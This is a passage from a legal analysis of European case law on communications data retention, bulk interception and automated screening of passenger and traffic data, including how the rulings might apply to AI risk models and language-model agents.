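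Rojszczak (2024), in *Data retention in the light of copyright infringements*, sees the judgment less as a break than as a necessary complement to the earlier case law. Robinson regards it as a further loosening but concedes that the precedent is arguably narrow, because so much in it depends on the details of the French scheme. The Court was also stricter than its adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who had seen no need for any prior review. Under the judgment, the reviewing body must refuse if linking the data would allow precise conclusions about a person whom officials suspect only of gross negligence. On the same day, in a case from Bolzano in Italy, the Court limited which offences states may treat as serious. Italian law allowed police to obtain phone records for any offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, which could include bicycle theft. The Court held that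 a national judge must be able to refuse access when an offence is manifestly not serious.

In 2020, the seriousness of storing IP addresses depended on what they could reveal. The 2024 ruling relaxed the doctrine by also taking into account how the company stores them. People's protection therefore depends on storage systems that customers cannot see and a regulator has to inspect.

In September 2026, Szpunar advised the Court on a Belgian retention law of 2022. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would extend the 2024 reasoning to all traffic and location data. States could then require companies to store everyone's records, even to fight crime, if the companies kept the categories of data strictly apart for the whole storage period. He still found that the Belgian rules fail, because they do not require this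 separation and, in some circumstances, let providers decide what to keep and for how long. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

Part of the Advocate General's argument is that companies must now keep a separate set of data for each purpose, which is burdensome and increases the risk of leaks. In *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, Berthélémy and Lund (2026), who work for EDRi and the campaign group IT-Pol Denmark, reply that the Court's own concessions since 2020 created this complexity, and that a plain ban would be simpler still. They are right that his proposal lowers the standard. It also would not obviously reduce the burden on companies, which would have to keep a separate store for each category of data.

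### What a state may order now

A state may not have the content of everyone's communications stored in advance, whatever its aim, because that would violate the essence of the right to privacy. For other data, how much a state may have stored depends on how revealing the data are and how important the aim is.

| Data | Aim | Whose data | How long | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic and location data | National security, under a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable | Everyone's | As long as strictly necessary; renewable if the threat continues | A court or independent body with binding powers reviews the order |
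| Traffic and location data, targeted | Serious crime, serious threats to public security, national security | People or places with an objective link to the aim | As long as strictly necessary; extendable | A court or independent body approves access |
| Traffic and location data that companies already hold (expedited retention) | Serious crime or national security, after an offence or on reasonable suspicion of one | Anyone whose data may shed light on the offence, including victims | A specified period; extendable | A court can review the order; access needs approval as above |
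| Source IP addresses | Serious crime, serious threats to public security, national security | Everyone's | As long as strictly necessary | Strict conditions on use, especially on tracking |
| IP addresses in watertight separation (since 2024) | Any crime, to identify a suspect | Everyone's | As long as strictly necessary | Prior review if linking the data could expose someone's private life |
| Names and contact details of subscribers | Any crime | Everyone's | No set limit | No prior review |

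The reason for storing data also limits who may see them later. Police investigating an ordinary offence may never obtain traffic or location data that companies stored to protect national security or fight serious crime. An intelligence service, however, may consult data stored to fight serious crime if it meets the conditions for access.

Targeted retention was meant to give police a lawful alternative to keeping everyone's records. A state may select people whom objective evidence links to serious crime, even indirectly. It may also select places with a high crime rate, or busy and strategic ones such as stations and airports. According to Robinson, only a handful of member states have legislated or proposed such schemes. Berthélémy and Lund object that Belgium's criteria cover almost the whole country, so its retention is targeted only in name. The Belgian Constitutional Court upheld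 that part of the law in 2024 without referring it to the Court of Justice, which has therefore not yet ruled on how much a targeted scheme may cover.

### A twelve-month order to build a risk model

Suppose a government orders every mobile operator to keep customers' location records for twelve months, so that an agency can train a model to predict who is likely to pose a danger. Twelve months is realistic, since MLex (2026) reports that Belgium's law requires the same.

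An order to store communications records to fight crime is unlawful if it covers everyone, however serious the crimes are. A shorter storage period and better security would not make it lawful, since Germany's rules had both and still failed.

A national security order has a better chance. The government would have to convince a court or independent body that it faces a serious and concrete threat, such as a terrorist group preparing attacks. The reviewers would then ask why the government needs twelve months of data. An order may be renewed if the threat continues, but each one must end at a foreseeable date. The Court has also held that the storage cannot be "systematic in nature".

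A risk model makes this condition much harder to meet. After an attack, an investigator wants to know who met the attackers in the preceding weeks, and records kept for a limited time serve that purpose. A developer wants the movements of millions of ordinary people to teach the model what normal behaviour looks like, and will want fresh data as habits change. The more a government stresses that its model needs complete and continuous records, the more its order looks like the systematic storage that the Court ruled out. A reviewing body that applied the 2020 judgment faithfully would probably refuse the order, or allow storage only for tracing suspects. Some reviewing bodies will probably be less strict. Berthélémy and Lund report that retention for national security has become permanent in practice in France and Denmark.

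If the reviewers did approve the order, the police could not obtain the location records to investigate burglaries. It is less clear whether they could use the model, because the Court's rule concerns access to retained data, and an agency could give the police a list of risk scores without the records themselves. The rule ought to cover the scores too, since they come from the records. Otherwise, an agency could avoid the rule by processing the data first. None of the retention rulings settles this question, or whether the agency may keep the model after twelve months, when the operators must erase the records used to train it.

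The government could instead use targeted retention and store data only around stations and in districts with high crime rates. This would be lawful if it chose the places using objective and non-discriminatory factors. But the records would contain much more about people who live in those districts than about anyone else, so a model trained on them would assess risk poorly in the rest of the country. Expedited retention would not solve this problem, because it covers only data that may help investigate a particular offence.

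If the Court adopts Szpunar's proposal, the operators could hold the location records apart from the names, but separation protects people less well here than it does with IP addresses. An outsider can learn little about a user from a single IP address without the provider's customer list. A year of location records shows where a phone is at night and during the working day, which in many cases is enough to identify the owner. The records would therefore allow precise conclusions about private lives even in a watertight store, and the order should fail on Szpunar's own test.

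### Do the records solve crimes?

Governments' most convincing argument for retention concerns online crime, where an IP address may be the only trace an offender leaves. Providers do not normally need to keep the address for billing once the connection has ended, so without a retention law it may be gone before the police ask. Several governments made this argument to the Court in 2020, giving the example of people who share images of child sexual abuse. The Court accepted it and therefore allowed the storage of source IP addresses. In 2024 it went further and accepted that without such data there was a "real risk of systemic impunity" for online offences. The argument does not depend on statistics, because it follows from how internet connections work. However, it supports storing only one kind of data for one purpose, which is much less than many governments have wanted.

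The evidence on call and location records consists largely of individual cases. The best known is that of Graham Dwyer, whom an Irish court sentenced to life in prison for murder in 2015. He challenged the use of phone data as evidence, and the Irish Supreme Court referred the matter to the EU court in Luxembourg, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU reaffirms prohibition of general and indiscriminate retention*. In April 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) confirmed that even fighting crimes this serious does not justify storing everyone's data.

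Such a case shows that phone records can help to convict a murderer, but not that the state must store everyone's records to get them. Companies keep some records for billing anyway, and the Court lets investigators of serious crime use these too. Police can also order a company to freeze the records it has as soon as they learn of a crime, and the order may cover the victim's contacts and the place where the crime happened. General retention adds only the records that would otherwise have been deleted by then. Those may matter a great deal when a body is found a year later, and hardly at all when police start investigating the same day. Measuring the benefit would require knowing how many investigations failed for lack of older records, which a list of successful prosecutions cannot show. The Court also doubts that much depends on retention, because it holds that, except for some offences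 committed online, effective prosecution generally relies on all the means available to investigators and not on a single one.

### Plans for a new EU law

The EU has had no retention law of its own since 2014. In November 2024 an EU expert group on access to data for law enforcement published its final report. Its members discussed access rules that would vary with the type and seriousness of the crime, the threat to victims, the purpose and the authority making the request. The European Commission opened an impact assessment on retention in May 2025, and a proposal was expected in 2026. Part of the pressure for a new law comes from the EU's e-Evidence Regulation of 2023, which creates orders for obtaining electronic evidence directly from service providers. Those orders are of little use if the provider has already deleted the data, and Robinson notes that people often name the lack of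 an EU retention duty as the biggest obstacle to the Regulation's success.

In September 2026 the Russian news site Lenta.ru reported in *В ЕС обеспокоились возможностью тотальной слежки* (2026) that Jean-Paul Garraud, a French member of the European Parliament, had submitted a question about a decision by EU justice ministers to have new retention rules drawn up. He warned that the rules could allow large-scale surveillance. Because the report gives an opponent's view of the decision, it is weak evidence of what the ministers agreed. In late November Berthélémy and Lund still referred to the Commission's "plans".

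Any new EU law would have to pass the test that the 2006 Directive failed, so its scope depends largely on the Belgian case. If the judges follow Szpunar, the Commission could propose that companies store everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, provided the companies keep the categories of data separate. If the judges reject his approach, an EU law can go no further than the tiers already allow, and one modelled on the 2006 Directive would be invalid for the same reasons.

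## Conditions for intercepting communications in bulk

When an agency taps a cable with its own equipment, no company has to store or hand over data, so the Court of Justice's limits on retention don't apply, but the European Convention on Human Rights does. The European Court of Human Rights has never held that the Convention forbids bulk interception. It examines whether national law contains enough safeguards against abuse, from capture until the agency deletes the material.

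### From wiretaps to bulk interception

The approach goes back to *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), in which five German lawyers complained that the authorities could monitor their post and phone calls without ever telling them. The court associated such powers with the police state and held that they were tolerable "only in so far as strictly necessary for safeguarding the democratic institutions". It accepted that espionage and terrorism made some law of this kind necessary, and ruled for Germany.

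*Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006) concerned what German law called strategic monitoring, in which the foreign intelligence service intercepted telecommunications to detect dangers such as an armed attack or international terrorism. A freelance journalist and a woman who took phone messages for her complained, and the European Court of Human Rights dismissed the case as manifestly ill-founded. It applied six safeguards it had developed for ordinary wiretaps. National law had to specify which offences could justify interception, which categories of people could have their communications intercepted, how long interception could last, how the authorities would examine and store the material, what precautions they had to take when sharing it, and when they had to erase it. Britain lost a similar case in 2008 because the public could not find out how its agencies selected, shared, stored and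 destroyed what they intercepted.

Russia required mobile operators to install equipment that gave the security services and police direct access to all mobile calls. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that the law's rules were not clear enough, including on when surveillance had to stop. Legal remedies were of little use because people had to prove an interception they had no way of finding out about. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), the court ruled against an anti-terrorism law that let the executive alone order surveillance of virtually anyone in the country, according to the court's factsheet *Mass surveillance*.

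Both governments lost, but the two judgments applied different standards. According to *National Security as Exception* (Duroy and Scheinin, 2026), the court in *Zakharov* left states a wide margin of appreciation, its term for the latitude given to national authorities. In the Hungarian case, it required the government to show that mass surveillance was strictly necessary. If the court had kept to the Hungarian standard, bulk interception would have faced much the same test as data retention does at the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

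In 2018 one chamber of the European Court of Human Rights cleared Sweden's system of bulk interception (Voorhoof, 2021, *European Court of Human Rights (Grand Chamber): Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden*), while another found fault with the British one. Both cases went to the Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, which decided them on 25 May 2021.

### Safeguards from start to finish

The European Court of Human Rights gave its fuller statement of the law in the British case, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). It accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk to find threats to national security, because hostile networks can now hide from ordinary surveillance and cyberattacks leave traces only online. States have wide discretion in deciding whether to have such a system, but less in running it.

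Two of the six older safeguards did not suit bulk interception, because an agency looking for unknown threats cannot name the offence or the category of suspect in advance. For the same reason, the court did not require reasonable suspicion. It instead called for "end-to-end safeguards", which require an assessment of necessity and proportionality at every stage.

**Capture.** The agency intercepts the traffic on chosen bearers (cables or other communication routes) and may discard some of it immediately. A body independent of the government, though not necessarily a court, must approve the operation beforehand and must be told its purpose and the bearers involved.

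Computers search the stored traffic using selectors. The application for approval must at least identify the categories of selectors. A strong selector, such as an email address, can single out one person. Before using any strong selector linked to an identifiable individual, the agency must record why it needs that selector, and someone inside the agency must check the reasoning.

**Examination.** Analysts look at the material for the first time.

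The agency stores the resulting intelligence, uses it to write reports and may share them. Before sending material abroad, it must make sure the recipient can store it securely and restrict further disclosure. An independent body must have control over such transfers.

An independent authority must supervise the whole process and have detailed records to work from. Anyone who suspects their communications have been intercepted must be able to complain to an independent body that gives reasons for its decisions and can order the agency to stop. The court did not require agencies to notify the people they have watched.

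In 2018, the chamber in the British case treated access to the data as a separate interference with privacy. According to the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021), the Grand Chamber abandoned this view and now sees a single interference that becomes more serious as the process goes on. The judges also doubted that metadata are less revealing than content, and applied the same safeguards to both.

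To decide whether a system meets these demands, the court examines whether national law clearly defines eight matters. The two judgments produced these results:

| What national law must define | United Kingdom | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for bulk interception | Broad, but acceptable if other safeguards compensate | Clearly limited to eight purposes |
| Circumstances in which someone's communications may be intercepted | Clear enough | Clear enough; agency must discard domestic traffic |
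| Procedure for approval | **Failed**: a minister approved warrants, and the selector rules fell short | Special court approves in advance |
| Selecting, examining and using material | Adequate apart from the selectors and a vague ministerial certificate | Adequate |
| Sharing with others | Adequate | **Failed**: no duty to consider privacy before sending material abroad |
| Duration, storage and destruction | Adequate, though the actual storage periods should have been public | Adequate overall, but no clear rule for deleting material without personal data |
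| Independent supervision | Effective | Effective |
| Independent review afterwards | Robust | **Failed**: supervisor may judge its own work and gives complainants no reasons |

### What the two countries lacked

Britain's system rested on an act of 2000, which Parliament had already replaced by the time of the judgment. The agency applied to a minister for a warrant that did not name the bearers or the categories of selectors. Analysts then added selectors themselves, choosing a reason from a drop-down menu and typing a short explanation of why the search was necessary and proportionate. An independent commissioner inspected these records and was impressed by them. The court nevertheless found three fundamental defects: warrants were not independently approved, applications did not include the categories of selectors, and selectors linked to individuals did not need prior internal approval.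 It held that good supervision and a strong complaints tribunal could not make up for these defects.

The judges voted unanimously against the interception regime. They also found that it did not protect confidential journalistic material well enough. However, they voted twelve to five to approve the rules under which Britain could ask foreign agencies for intercepted material.

Sweden, unlike Britain, had a special court that approved each operation for up to six months. A representative for privacy interests attended its sessions except in urgent cases, and an inspectorate carried out 102 inspections in eight years. But the law did not require the agency, before sending material abroad, to weigh the harm to the people in it or check how the recipient would protect it. The government argued that partner agencies share an interest in secrecy, but the European Court of Human Rights found this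 insufficient and noted that Britain already imposed such a duty. The inspectorate also handled individual complaints, although it might have to judge operations it had supervised, and it told complainants only that it had investigated. The court ruled against Sweden by fifteen votes to two.

### If a model reads everything

Selectors already run automatically, and the court did not object to that. A selector checks whether a message contains a string, such as a suspect's email address, or meets a combination of conditions. A language model can instead read for meaning, and an agency could place one at the point of capture to read every message and decide what to keep. No Strasbourg judgment has dealt with such a system, so its legal position has to be inferred from the court's 2021 reasoning.

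Taken literally, that reasoning would make a model's reading of messages a minor interference. The court held that capturing communications and immediately discarding some of them is not a "particularly significant interference", and it treated examination as beginning when an analyst first sees something. A model could therefore read all of a country's cross-border email and discard nearly all of it without any "examination" taking place. The Swedish judgment has a similar implication. The judges accepted that the agency may keep raw material containing personal data for up to a year, and described raw material as information that has not yet undergone manual treatment. By that description, messages that a model had read and sorted would still be raw.

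A better reading is that the intrusion depends on how much the agency can learn about a person, whether a human or a machine reads the messages. The court rejected the argument that privacy is at stake only once communications are examined. It held that automatic processing increases the need for safeguards, and that the need is greatest where "information about a particular person will be analysed" or an analyst examines the content. The first of these cases does not mention a human. If a model analyses the meaning of messages as they are captured, the most serious intrusion happens at the start and affects everyone whose messages are captured.

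Having a model read everything collected in bulk would also undercut one of the governments' own arguments. The Netherlands told the court that bulk interception is not automatically more intrusive than tapping one suspect's phone, because analysts go through nearly everything a suspect says but only a small part of what they collect in bulk.

Governments have a serious argument that nobody learns anything if a program reads a message, discards it and records nothing, and that a good model might pass fewer innocent messages to analysts than crude search terms do. This seems right if the model only decides whether to keep or delete each message, but it is wrong if the system also stores a summary, a label or a risk score, because the agency then holds a new record about the sender. Even a system that only keeps or deletes messages would trouble the three judges who wrote a joint opinion in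 the British case. They considered capture itself a significant interference, partly because people who suspect that they are being watched change their behaviour. They also complained that the court knew nothing about how agencies decide what to discard. That decision would determine almost everything that follows if a model made it at the point of capture.

The rules on selectors would also need adapting. An instruction to find people who seem to be losing faith in peaceful protest is not a strong selector, because it contains no name or address, but it could return a list of named people. If the court followed the purpose of its rule, it would require prior approval for any search likely to single out individuals. Written justifications would also be less useful to inspectors, because a model can produce thousands of well-phrased explanations of necessity, and a good one would no longer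 be a sign that someone had thought about the question.

Two British rules kept people involved. Analysts could open only material that the selectors had placed on an index, and nobody could write an intelligence report about a communication that an analyst had not viewed. The court mentioned both rules in describing arrangements that it found largely adequate, but did not hold that the Convention requires them. A state that let a model write the reports would remove a safeguard that the Convention may or may not require.

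AI could also weaken a government's case for storing data for a long time. Britain kept metadata for up to several months, longer than content, because piecing together small items to reveal an unknown threat took "more analytical work, over a lengthy period". The judges accepted that explanation, but it justifies much less storage if software can do the work in hours. The agency could still reply that an old record may become important only after a new lead appears.

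The campaign group Access Now argued to the court that machine learning had made large datasets more invasive, because algorithms can draw inferences from them. The judges did not address the point about algorithms, but they agreed that analysis of metadata collected in bulk can give an intimate picture of a person.

### Has the court stopped weighing necessity?

Duroy and Scheinin strongly criticized this case law in June 2026. They argue that human rights law requires a court to apply the whole test for limiting a right, from respect for the right's essence to proportionality, but that in mass surveillance cases the Strasbourg court now examines only the basis in law and leaves the rest to governments. In their view, national security was meant to be an aim that could justify an intrusion after scrutiny, but it has in effect become an exception to the right. They searched both 2021 judgments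 for the word "proportionality" and found that wherever the court used it in its own assessment, it was describing a task for national authorities.

Their strongest evidence is about whether bulk interception is useful. The court called it vital, but Duroy and Scheinin point out that governments have not publicly shown that it finds unknown threats. They cite SURVEILLE, an EU-funded project that in 2015 rated mass surveillance medium at best for usability and very high for intrusion. They also argue that terrorists are too rare for a search of everyone's messages to find them efficiently. Suppose 500 people in a population of 50 million are planning attacks, and a system detects 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 495 plotters and about 500,000 innocent people. The false alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000 for the two groups to be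 about the same size.

Duroy and Scheinin think that better machine learning does not remove this limit. They may be too pessimistic about error rates, but what agencies use bulk interception for matters more. The court relied on Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, who had studied secret material and concluded that no alternative could replace bulk interception, partly because nobody can predict the route a message will take. Duroy and Scheinin examined six short case descriptions in the reviewer's 2015 report and found that in at least four, and possibly all six, the agency already had a suspicion and used bulk data to follow it up. The published cases therefore support using bulk interception to pursue leads, but do little to support the claim that it discovers unknown threats, which was a large part of the governments' case for dropping the reasonable suspicion requirement.

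The judgments require national bodies to assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, and the court examined to some extent whether those bodies worked, so the claim that it has given up on proportionality is overstated. In the British case, for example, the court noted that inspectors had looked at 970 warrants in 2016, equal to 61 percent of those in force at the end of the year. Both governments lost, even though the court praised Sweden's system in most respects.

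The value of this delegation depends on who receives the task. The three judges who wrote the joint opinion doubted that a colleague inside the agency would assess a request impartially, and wanted a judge to approve selectors aimed at identified people. They also objected to the court's overall assessment, which lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. In their view, the absence of a minimum safeguard should always be a violation. In the Swedish case, Judge Pinto de Albuquerque criticised his colleagues for taking the government's word. The agency's duty to keep detailed logs appeared only in internal instructions, yet the majority saw no reason to doubt that the agency kept them. The majority also did not know how the special court decided on selectors aimed at individuals. On this point, the record supports Duroy and Scheinin's complaint about trust.

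The court's method can still be defended. Judges in Strasbourg cannot see the secret files, so they are badly placed to measure what an interception programme achieves. An authorising body with security clearance can see them, and the court can at least check that such a body exists, is independent and has the power to refuse. Duroy and Scheinin acknowledge that some commentators defend the approach as proper restraint towards national institutions, including Robert Spano, who signed the Swedish judgment as the court's president. Centrum för rättvisa, the Swedish foundation that brought the case, also welcomed the ruling. In its *European Court of Human Rights*, the foundation's head, Fredrik Bergman, described surveillance as vital to safety, provided that robust safeguards accompany it.

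The defence succeeds only if the safeguards work, as the court made explicit in *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (January 2022). Two lawyers and two organisations had challenged Bulgaria's laws on secret surveillance and on access to stored communications data. The court found violations on both counts, emphasised how the surveillance law was applied in practice, and reminded Bulgaria that it had to change its law. In May 2024 the court ruled against Poland over secret surveillance and over a duty on companies to keep communications data.

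Neither case concerned the bulk tapping of cables, so they do not show that the court would examine a British or Swedish agency's practice as closely. Duroy and Scheinin suspect that it would not. They contrast the court's trust in Western European governments with its demands on Russia and Hungary, and are unsure whether the recent judgments mark a general change or a double standard. They see some hope in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), where the court found that a Russian law impaired the essence of the right to private life, but would like the court to apply the same idea to a Western state.

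### How the two courts differ on bulk powers

The Court of Justice prohibits some measures outright, such as general access to the content of communications, and allows the storage of everyone's traffic and location data only when there is a serious threat to national security. The Strasbourg court, by contrast, allows states to intercept both content and metadata in bulk without pointing to a particular threat, and their grounds may include serious crime, as Britain's did. To do so, states must have independent approval, controlled selectors, continuous supervision and a working remedy.

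Norway, which intervened in the British case, urged the Strasbourg judges not to borrow the stricter Luxembourg concepts. Duroy and Scheinin argue that Strasbourg has since influenced the Court of Justice, and that the Court of Justice has weakened its position by allowing general storage for national security. The two courts' positions have moved closer, but the Court of Justice made that change in October 2020, seven months before the Strasbourg Grand Chamber ruled, so only the 2018 chamber judgments and older cases could have influenced it.

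Governments have a reason to tap cables themselves rather than get data from phone companies. The Court of Justice forbids them to make the companies hand over everyone's call records, even for national security, but the European Convention on Human Rights lets an agency capture the same records from a cable, along with the content of the calls, if it meets certain conditions. An agency with capable AI gains more from tapping cables than one that depends on analysts, because it can use far more of what it captures.

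## Limits on letting machines analyse the data

A state that has everyone's records, whether it had companies store them or tapped a cable itself, still has to find the few people it is looking for. The Court of Justice has ruled three times on software that does this by checking everyone's data against a set of criteria. It has attached conditions each time but has never forbidden the method outright. All three rulings came before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

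### Airline bookings and Opinion 1/15

A passenger name record (PNR) is the file an airline creates for a booking. It contains the itinerary, contact and payment details, baggage information and the names of people on the same reservation. Airlines kept these files for their own business until the United States made them hand the files over after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement* describes how attacks in Madrid in 2004 and Paris in 2015 pushed the EU towards its own scheme.

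Canada also wanted the passenger files, and the European Parliament asked the Court of Justice to check a draft agreement before the EU concluded it. In Opinion 1/15, the Court of Justice (2017) found that the draft violated the Charter. The draft described some of the data too vaguely. It would also have let Canada use sensitive data, such as information revealing a passenger's religion or health, and keep every passenger's file for up to five years, even after the passenger had gone home without arousing suspicion.

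The Court nevertheless accepted the core of the scheme, in which Canadian software would analyse every passenger's file before the plane landed. It reasoned that leaving out some travellers would defeat the purpose of finding people the authorities did not yet know about, and that everyone who crosses a border has to accept checks anyway. The evidence that the analysis worked was thin. According to the Commission, the data had led to 178 arrests among 28 million travellers in the year to March 2015, or about one in 157,000. The Court did not ask how many of those people border officers would have caught without the software.

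The Court's conditions respond to the risk of error. The software analyses unverified data, so some of its results will be wrong, as the French government and the Commission both conceded. The Court therefore required the models and criteria to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and to identify people who might be under "reasonable suspicion" of terrorism or serious transnational crime. A person must re-examine each match before the authorities take any measure against the passenger. Canada and the EU also had to review the models together, using statistics and international research.

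The Court also allowed Canada to use all passengers' files to test its models and define new ones, because it regarded this as part of border control. That seems to cover training a machine learning model, at least until the passengers leave the country.

### How the French algorithms work

Article L. 851-3 of the French Internal Security Code lets the state scan networks for signs of terrorism. An intelligence service draws up parameters that it believes reveal a terrorist threat, and the prime minister authorises them after consulting an oversight commission, the CNCTR. Software then checks the traffic and location data of all users against the parameters. In the version the Court of Justice examined, the phone and internet companies ran the software themselves and gave the service no names.

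If someone's data fit the parameters, the prime minister can authorise the service to identify them and collect their records. The service has 60 days to use the records and must then destroy them, unless they contain serious evidence of a terrorist threat. An algorithm's first authorisation lasts two months. Any renewal request must state how many identifiers the algorithm flagged and how relevant the alerts were, so the commission learns something about the error rate. The first algorithm started in October 2017, and a 2021 law made the power permanent and extended it to web addresses.

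In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice held that the data scanned by France's software were personal even though the software worked without names, because the authorities could later identify anyone whose data it had checked. The Court classed the scan as general and indiscriminate processing and as a particularly serious interference, partly because the data were likely to reveal what people had looked at online. The interference exists "regardless of how that data is used subsequently", so under EU law an agency that has a machine read everyone's records intrudes on everyone, even if no official ever sees the results. The European Court of Human Rights has been less clear about this.

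*Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024), a speech by one of the Court's judges, lists the conditions. Three of them also apply to storing everyone's records: a serious threat to national security, a strictly limited period, and binding review by a court or an independent body. The requirements for the criteria and for human re-examination are the same as in Opinion 1/15, and the authorities must regularly check that the models and databases are still reliable and up to date.

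Following one person's traffic and location data in real time is a separate measure with a stricter test. Authorities may do this only if they have a valid reason to suspect the person of involvement in terrorism, and a court or independent body must approve it in advance, or shortly afterwards in an emergency. The Court also required authorities to publish general information about automated analysis. If they use that analysis to identify someone for closer examination, they must tell that person once doing so would no longer endanger their work.

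The French system already met some of these requirements, since authorisations expired and an official had to decide before the service learned a name. But the commission's opinion did not bind the prime minister at the time, so the independent control fell short. The time limit is a harder problem, as it is with data retention, because an algorithm that looks for unknown terrorists has no natural end point.

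### The EU's passenger directive and its errors

The EU's PNR Directive of 2016 requires airlines to send the files of all passengers entering or leaving the EU to a passenger information unit in each member state. States may also include flights within the EU. The unit's software checks the files against databases and "pre-determined criteria", which are profiles based on past and current investigations. Staff examine each match and decide whether to pass it on to the police or another authority.

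The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the Directive. In June 2022, the Court of Justice (2022) upheld the Directive but interpreted it very narrowly. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, accused the judges of inventing rules that are not in its text. For example, the Directive requires states to keep the data for five years, but the Court allows six months unless there is objective evidence that a passenger poses a risk. Thönnes, who had worked on a similar case for a German civil rights group, thinks the Court should have struck the Directive down.

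The Court cited Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, when human reviewers found that at least five out of six people flagged by the software were wrong matches. This figure combines database comparisons with profiling, so it does not show the error rate of profiling alone. A database comparison can also flag a traveller who merely has the same name as a wanted person.

The judges held that errors on this scale limit the system's suitability but do not make it unsuitable, because it had already helped to identify dangerous passengers. Its suitability "essentially depends" on the human check. The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, had found the Commission's evidence of usefulness insufficient, because the circumstances of its thirteen case studies were not available. According to eucrim, the Commission argued that the system left honest travellers alone, since only a small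 fraction of passengers' data reached law enforcement. That small fraction is weak evidence of how many offenders the system found or missed.

| | Opinion 1/15 | *La Quadrature du Net* | *Ligue des droits humains* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Passengers between the EU and Canada | All phone and internet users | Passengers entering or leaving the EU, and some within it |
| When software may screen everyone | Before every arrival | Under a serious threat to national security, for a limited period | Always at the EU's outer borders; on all flights within the EU only under a terrorist threat |
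| Criteria | Specific, reliable, non-discriminatory | Specific, reliable, non-discriminatory | As before; must also count facts in the passenger's favour and avoid indirect discrimination |
| Human review | Before any adverse measure | Before any adverse measure | Before the police receive a match |
| Control | Joint review by Canada and the EU | Court or independent body with binding powers | Data protection officer, supervisory authority and courts |

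The Court is more lenient with passenger data because they cover only one part of a person's life and travellers expect checks at a border. However, it let states compare the files only with databases of wanted people and objects. It feared that comparing them with any database a state chose would turn into "data mining" and produce detailed profiles of people merely because they were flying. It also barred Belgium from using the files for its intelligence services' general monitoring work.

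Human review has to be more than a formality, so states must give staff clear rules for judging matches, the unit must document its work, and the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's. The passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. In court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

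The Court did not explain what the rules for reviewers should contain. In *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula doubt that staff can engage seriously with thousands of false matches. They also cite research showing that people tend to rely too much on a computer's recommendations and agree most readily with those that fit their own prejudices. The second bias is harder to detect, and it would mainly affect minorities about whom reviewers already hold stereotypes.

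In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court also held that a German agency's credit score was itself an automated decision if a bank relied heavily on it, even though a bank employee formally refused the loan. The case concerned the GDPR, but the Law Enforcement Directive restricts decisions based solely on automated processing in a similar way. By analogy, a risk score that officers nearly always follow would count as an automated decision, even if an officer formally approved the result.

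### Paragraph 194 and self-learning systems

In paragraph 194 of *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court held that the Directive's reference to pre-determined criteria rules out AI "in self-learning systems ('machine learning')" that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review". The Court also reasoned in paragraph 195 that, because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program flagged someone. That would make the individual review pointless and could deprive the person of the right to a judicial remedy under Article 47 of the Charter.

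Commentators disagree about how much this forbids. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, read it broadly in *Court ruling on passenger data* and concluded that black-box machine learning may not be used to score passengers. The wording partly supports him, because the Court uses "machine learning" as a synonym for self-learning systems, and the phrase about changing the criteria can be read as describing all such systems.

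The phrase can also be read narrowly, as excluding only systems that rewrite their own criteria. On this reading, an agency could use almost any model as long as somebody approved its updates. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), repeats the phrase and omits the point about opacity, but press releases do not bind the Court.

Thönnes takes a middle position. He identifies two grounds for prohibiting a system, that it changes its criteria without human involvement and that it is too opaque for anyone to challenge its results in court. He notes that the Court left open whether one ground is enough. Thönnes also warns that security agencies could get round the ban "if they just use the right AI systems", such as ones that learn with human involvement at certain steps. The best reading seems to be that either ground is enough. The rule about changing criteria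 comes from one word in the Directive, while the objection to opacity rests on the Charter and would apply even to a model that never changes.

| System | Narrow reading: no self-changing criteria | Either ground is enough | Broad reading: no black-box learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier | Allowed | Allowed if staff can explain each match | Allowed only if it is not a black box |
| Regularly retrained model | Allowed if a person reviews each version | Allowed if the review is real and staff can explain matches | Allowed only if it is not a black box |
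| Language model agent | Depends on whether choosing its own steps counts as changing the process | Barred in practice | Barred |

Developers train a frozen classifier on past cases and then stop updating it, so it applies the same standard to every passenger. Its criteria are pre-determined in that they exist before the flight. However, the Directive expects the passenger information unit to set them, and nobody sets the weights inside a large neural network. A short list of weighted factors would easily meet this requirement. If the unit used a deep network, it would have to show a judge why a particular passenger was flagged, and a general accuracy score does not show that.

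Retraining is acceptable in itself, because the Court requires units to update their criteria regularly to reduce false positives. It is harder to say what counts as review. If an updated model goes live automatically every night, it is unlawful on every reading. If an official approves each version after seeing that its accuracy has improved, that may satisfy the narrow reading, but the official has reviewed only the model's results, while the Court mentioned the criteria and their weighting.

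A language model agent's weights usually stay the same while it works, so a government could argue that it is not self-learning. But an agent that receives an instruction such as "find passengers who may be drug couriers" decides what looks suspicious, which records to open next and how much each fact matters, and it may decide differently in the next case. That defeats the purpose of pre-determined criteria even though the model has learned nothing. An agent that keeps notes on earlier cases and consults them later comes even closer to the self-learning systems the Court described. Any agent would also have to stay within the databases of wanted people and objects. An agent can write out reasons for each match, but those reasons may not be what produced the result.

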